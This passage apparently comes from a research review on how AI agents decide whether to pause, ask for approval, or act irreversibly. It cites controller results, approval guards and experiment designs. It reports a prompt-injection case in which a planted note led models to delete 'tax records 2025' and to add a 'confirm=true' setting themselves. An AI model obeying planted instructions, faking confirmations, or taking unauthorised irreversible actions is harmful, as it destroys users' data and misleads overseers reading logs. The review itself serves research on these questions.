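4. They scored each run as $y = s - \lambda c - \eta r$. Here $s$ is success at the task, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set how much the last two count.

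The score for asking minus the score for acting directly estimates the value of pausing at that point. The researchers collected 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. They ran each option only once, so single estimates are noisy. When they repeated the procedure, the best option changed at 345 of the 725 decision points that the repeats had in common.

They used the outcomes to train a controller called SURE-Act, a small separate model that predicts the success, cost and error of each option and picks the one with the highest predicted score. The agent itself stays as it was. On recorded decision points, the researchers compared many ways of choosing against the best fixed policy, meaning the single kind of step that would have scored highest if the agent always took it:

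| Way of choosing the next step | Score relative to the best fixed policy |
|---|---|
| SURE-Act | +0.009 |
| Prompting a model to choose | −0.002 |
| Prompting a model to reason in writing, then choose | −0.025 |
| Always ask the user | −0.165 |
| Always make the irreversible change | −0.210 |

Always asking was almost as bad as always committing. Written reasoning also made the prompted choices slightly worse. SURE-Act's advantage is small and may not hold for other families of tasks.

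On whole tasks, the controller raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.022 to 0.058 for agents of three sizes on kinds of task it had not seen, although for two of the three the gain could be zero after accounting for the similarity of related tasks. The gain depended on a rule that returned control to the agent after the controller picked the same kind of step three times in a row. Without this rule, the controller lowered the score by 0.071. Unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every evaluation with reported figures for them, so the researchers describe the result as being about task competence, not safety.

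Any caution that SURE-Act adds belongs to the whole system. If the server agent runs under such a controller and stops to ask the owner, its reasoning trace may contain nothing about the risk, because another model made the decision. The same is true of *CASEL* (2026), a layer that can send an action for checking, clarification or approval. It multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the likely damage, as in the earlier example of 5% times 1,000. A system can therefore weigh the value of a pause explicitly even when the language model inside it does not.

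### Where a visible stop comes from

An agent may stop before deleting something because the harness requires approval, because it was instructed or trained to ask first, or because of something about the particular case. These three kinds of stop can look identical in a log.

An experimenter can test whether an approval step is what makes an agent stop by removing the step and seeing whether the agent still stops, but many products have no such step. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect agents to tools. They found that 32 had no approval step by default and seven asked the user before ordinary tool calls. In 39 of the 41, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference.

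Yao and colleagues also ran agents in four toolkits without an approval step. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another, called "tax records 2025". GPT-4o-mini tried to delete it in all 80 runs, Gemma 4 26B-A4B in 8, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. Every attempt succeeded, and the differences in restraint came from the models. In another version, the tool deleted notes only if the call included the setting "confirm=true". Even when the planted text didn't mention this setting, the models added it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts. A log of those runs would include a confirmation that no person had given.

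An approval step can depend on whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far someone can undo their effects, and built a guard that uses these classes to decide when to ask for approval. On recorded runs, it stopped the relevant action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a guard that only distinguished reading from writing. It added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. An agent behind this guard would appear to use judgement, pausing before irreversible actions and carrying on with reversible ones, but the pauses would come from the guard's list of tool classes.

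To test whether an agent asks before acting because of an instruction, researchers can delete the instruction from the prompt and run the agent again. Instructions can account for much of this asking. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy on when to ask, they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions.

Designers can also give an agent a place to pause without telling it to ask anyone. In March 2025, Anthropic described a tool called "think" for its Claude models. The tool only records the thought that Claude passes to it, which lets Claude stop between actions and check, for instance, whether the next one breaks a rule. Claude can call the tool only if someone has provided it, and the prompt may also say when to use it, so a logged call may be a response to those instructions. Removing them would test whether Claude still calls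 the tool, and still does so before risky actions.

*When Tools Lie* (2026), a small pilot with 31 mathematics problems and tools that returned corrupted results, found that requiring agents to pause worked better than giving them the option. Agents that had to reconsider always recovered from the corruption. Agents with an optional check also did well when they used it, but overall they did little better than agents with no check. The problems were easy enough to solve without the tool, which probably helped the agents that had to reconsider.

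Editing a prompt doesn't remove a rule the model learned in training, so experimenters have to vary the consequences and the wording separately to tell which one the model responds to. As a crude baseline, Pochampally wrote a rule that asks for permission whenever the scenario contains one of 14 risky-sounding words. The rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), whereas the models responded to between 46% and 71% of them. In a separate set of scenarios, changing "remove" to "permanently delete" shifted the models' average rate of acting by 2 percentage points, while changing the file from a disposable cache to a thesis lowered it by 28 points. Each of these comparisons used only four scenarios, but the results are decent evidence that the models respond to consequences, at least when they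 are judging a proposed action.

### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment that changes only whether an action is reversible and measures how long a language model reasons before taking it, but research on simulated robots offers a design for one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs each irreversible task with a reversible twin of the same shape and difficulty. In one irreversible task, a drain pulls in anything that gets too close. Its twin has a drain of the same size in the same position, but the pull is slightly weaker than the robot's maximum force, so the robot can escape. If performance drops only in the irreversible version, irreversibility caused the drop.

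For the server agent, the two matched versions of the task could differ only in a line saying that last night's backup succeeded or that it failed, with both lines the same length. The experimenter would remove any approval step and any instruction to ask, keep the effort setting fixed, and run each version many times. About 100 runs of each would be enough to distinguish an agent asking in 60% of runs from one asking in 40%. The experimenter would count reasoning tokens, look-ups and questions separately.

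A backup also changes which option is better and by how much. Models tend to write more when a choice is close, so an agent might reason for longer without a backup because the options are closer, not because the stakes are higher. One way to avoid this problem is to multiply every consequence by the same factor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone needs the files, losing needed files costs 1,000, and keeping the directory costs 90 in storage. Deleting has an expected cost of 100, so keeping is slightly better. If the agent could find out for certain whether anyone needs the files, it would keep the directory only a tenth of the time, and its expected cost would fall from 90 to 9. Finding out is therefore worth up to 81.

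If both costs are divided by 100, keeping is still better by the same proportion, but finding out is worth only 0.81. If a check costs 5, the agent should make it in the first version but not in the second. A model that writes more only because the options are close would write about as much in both versions.
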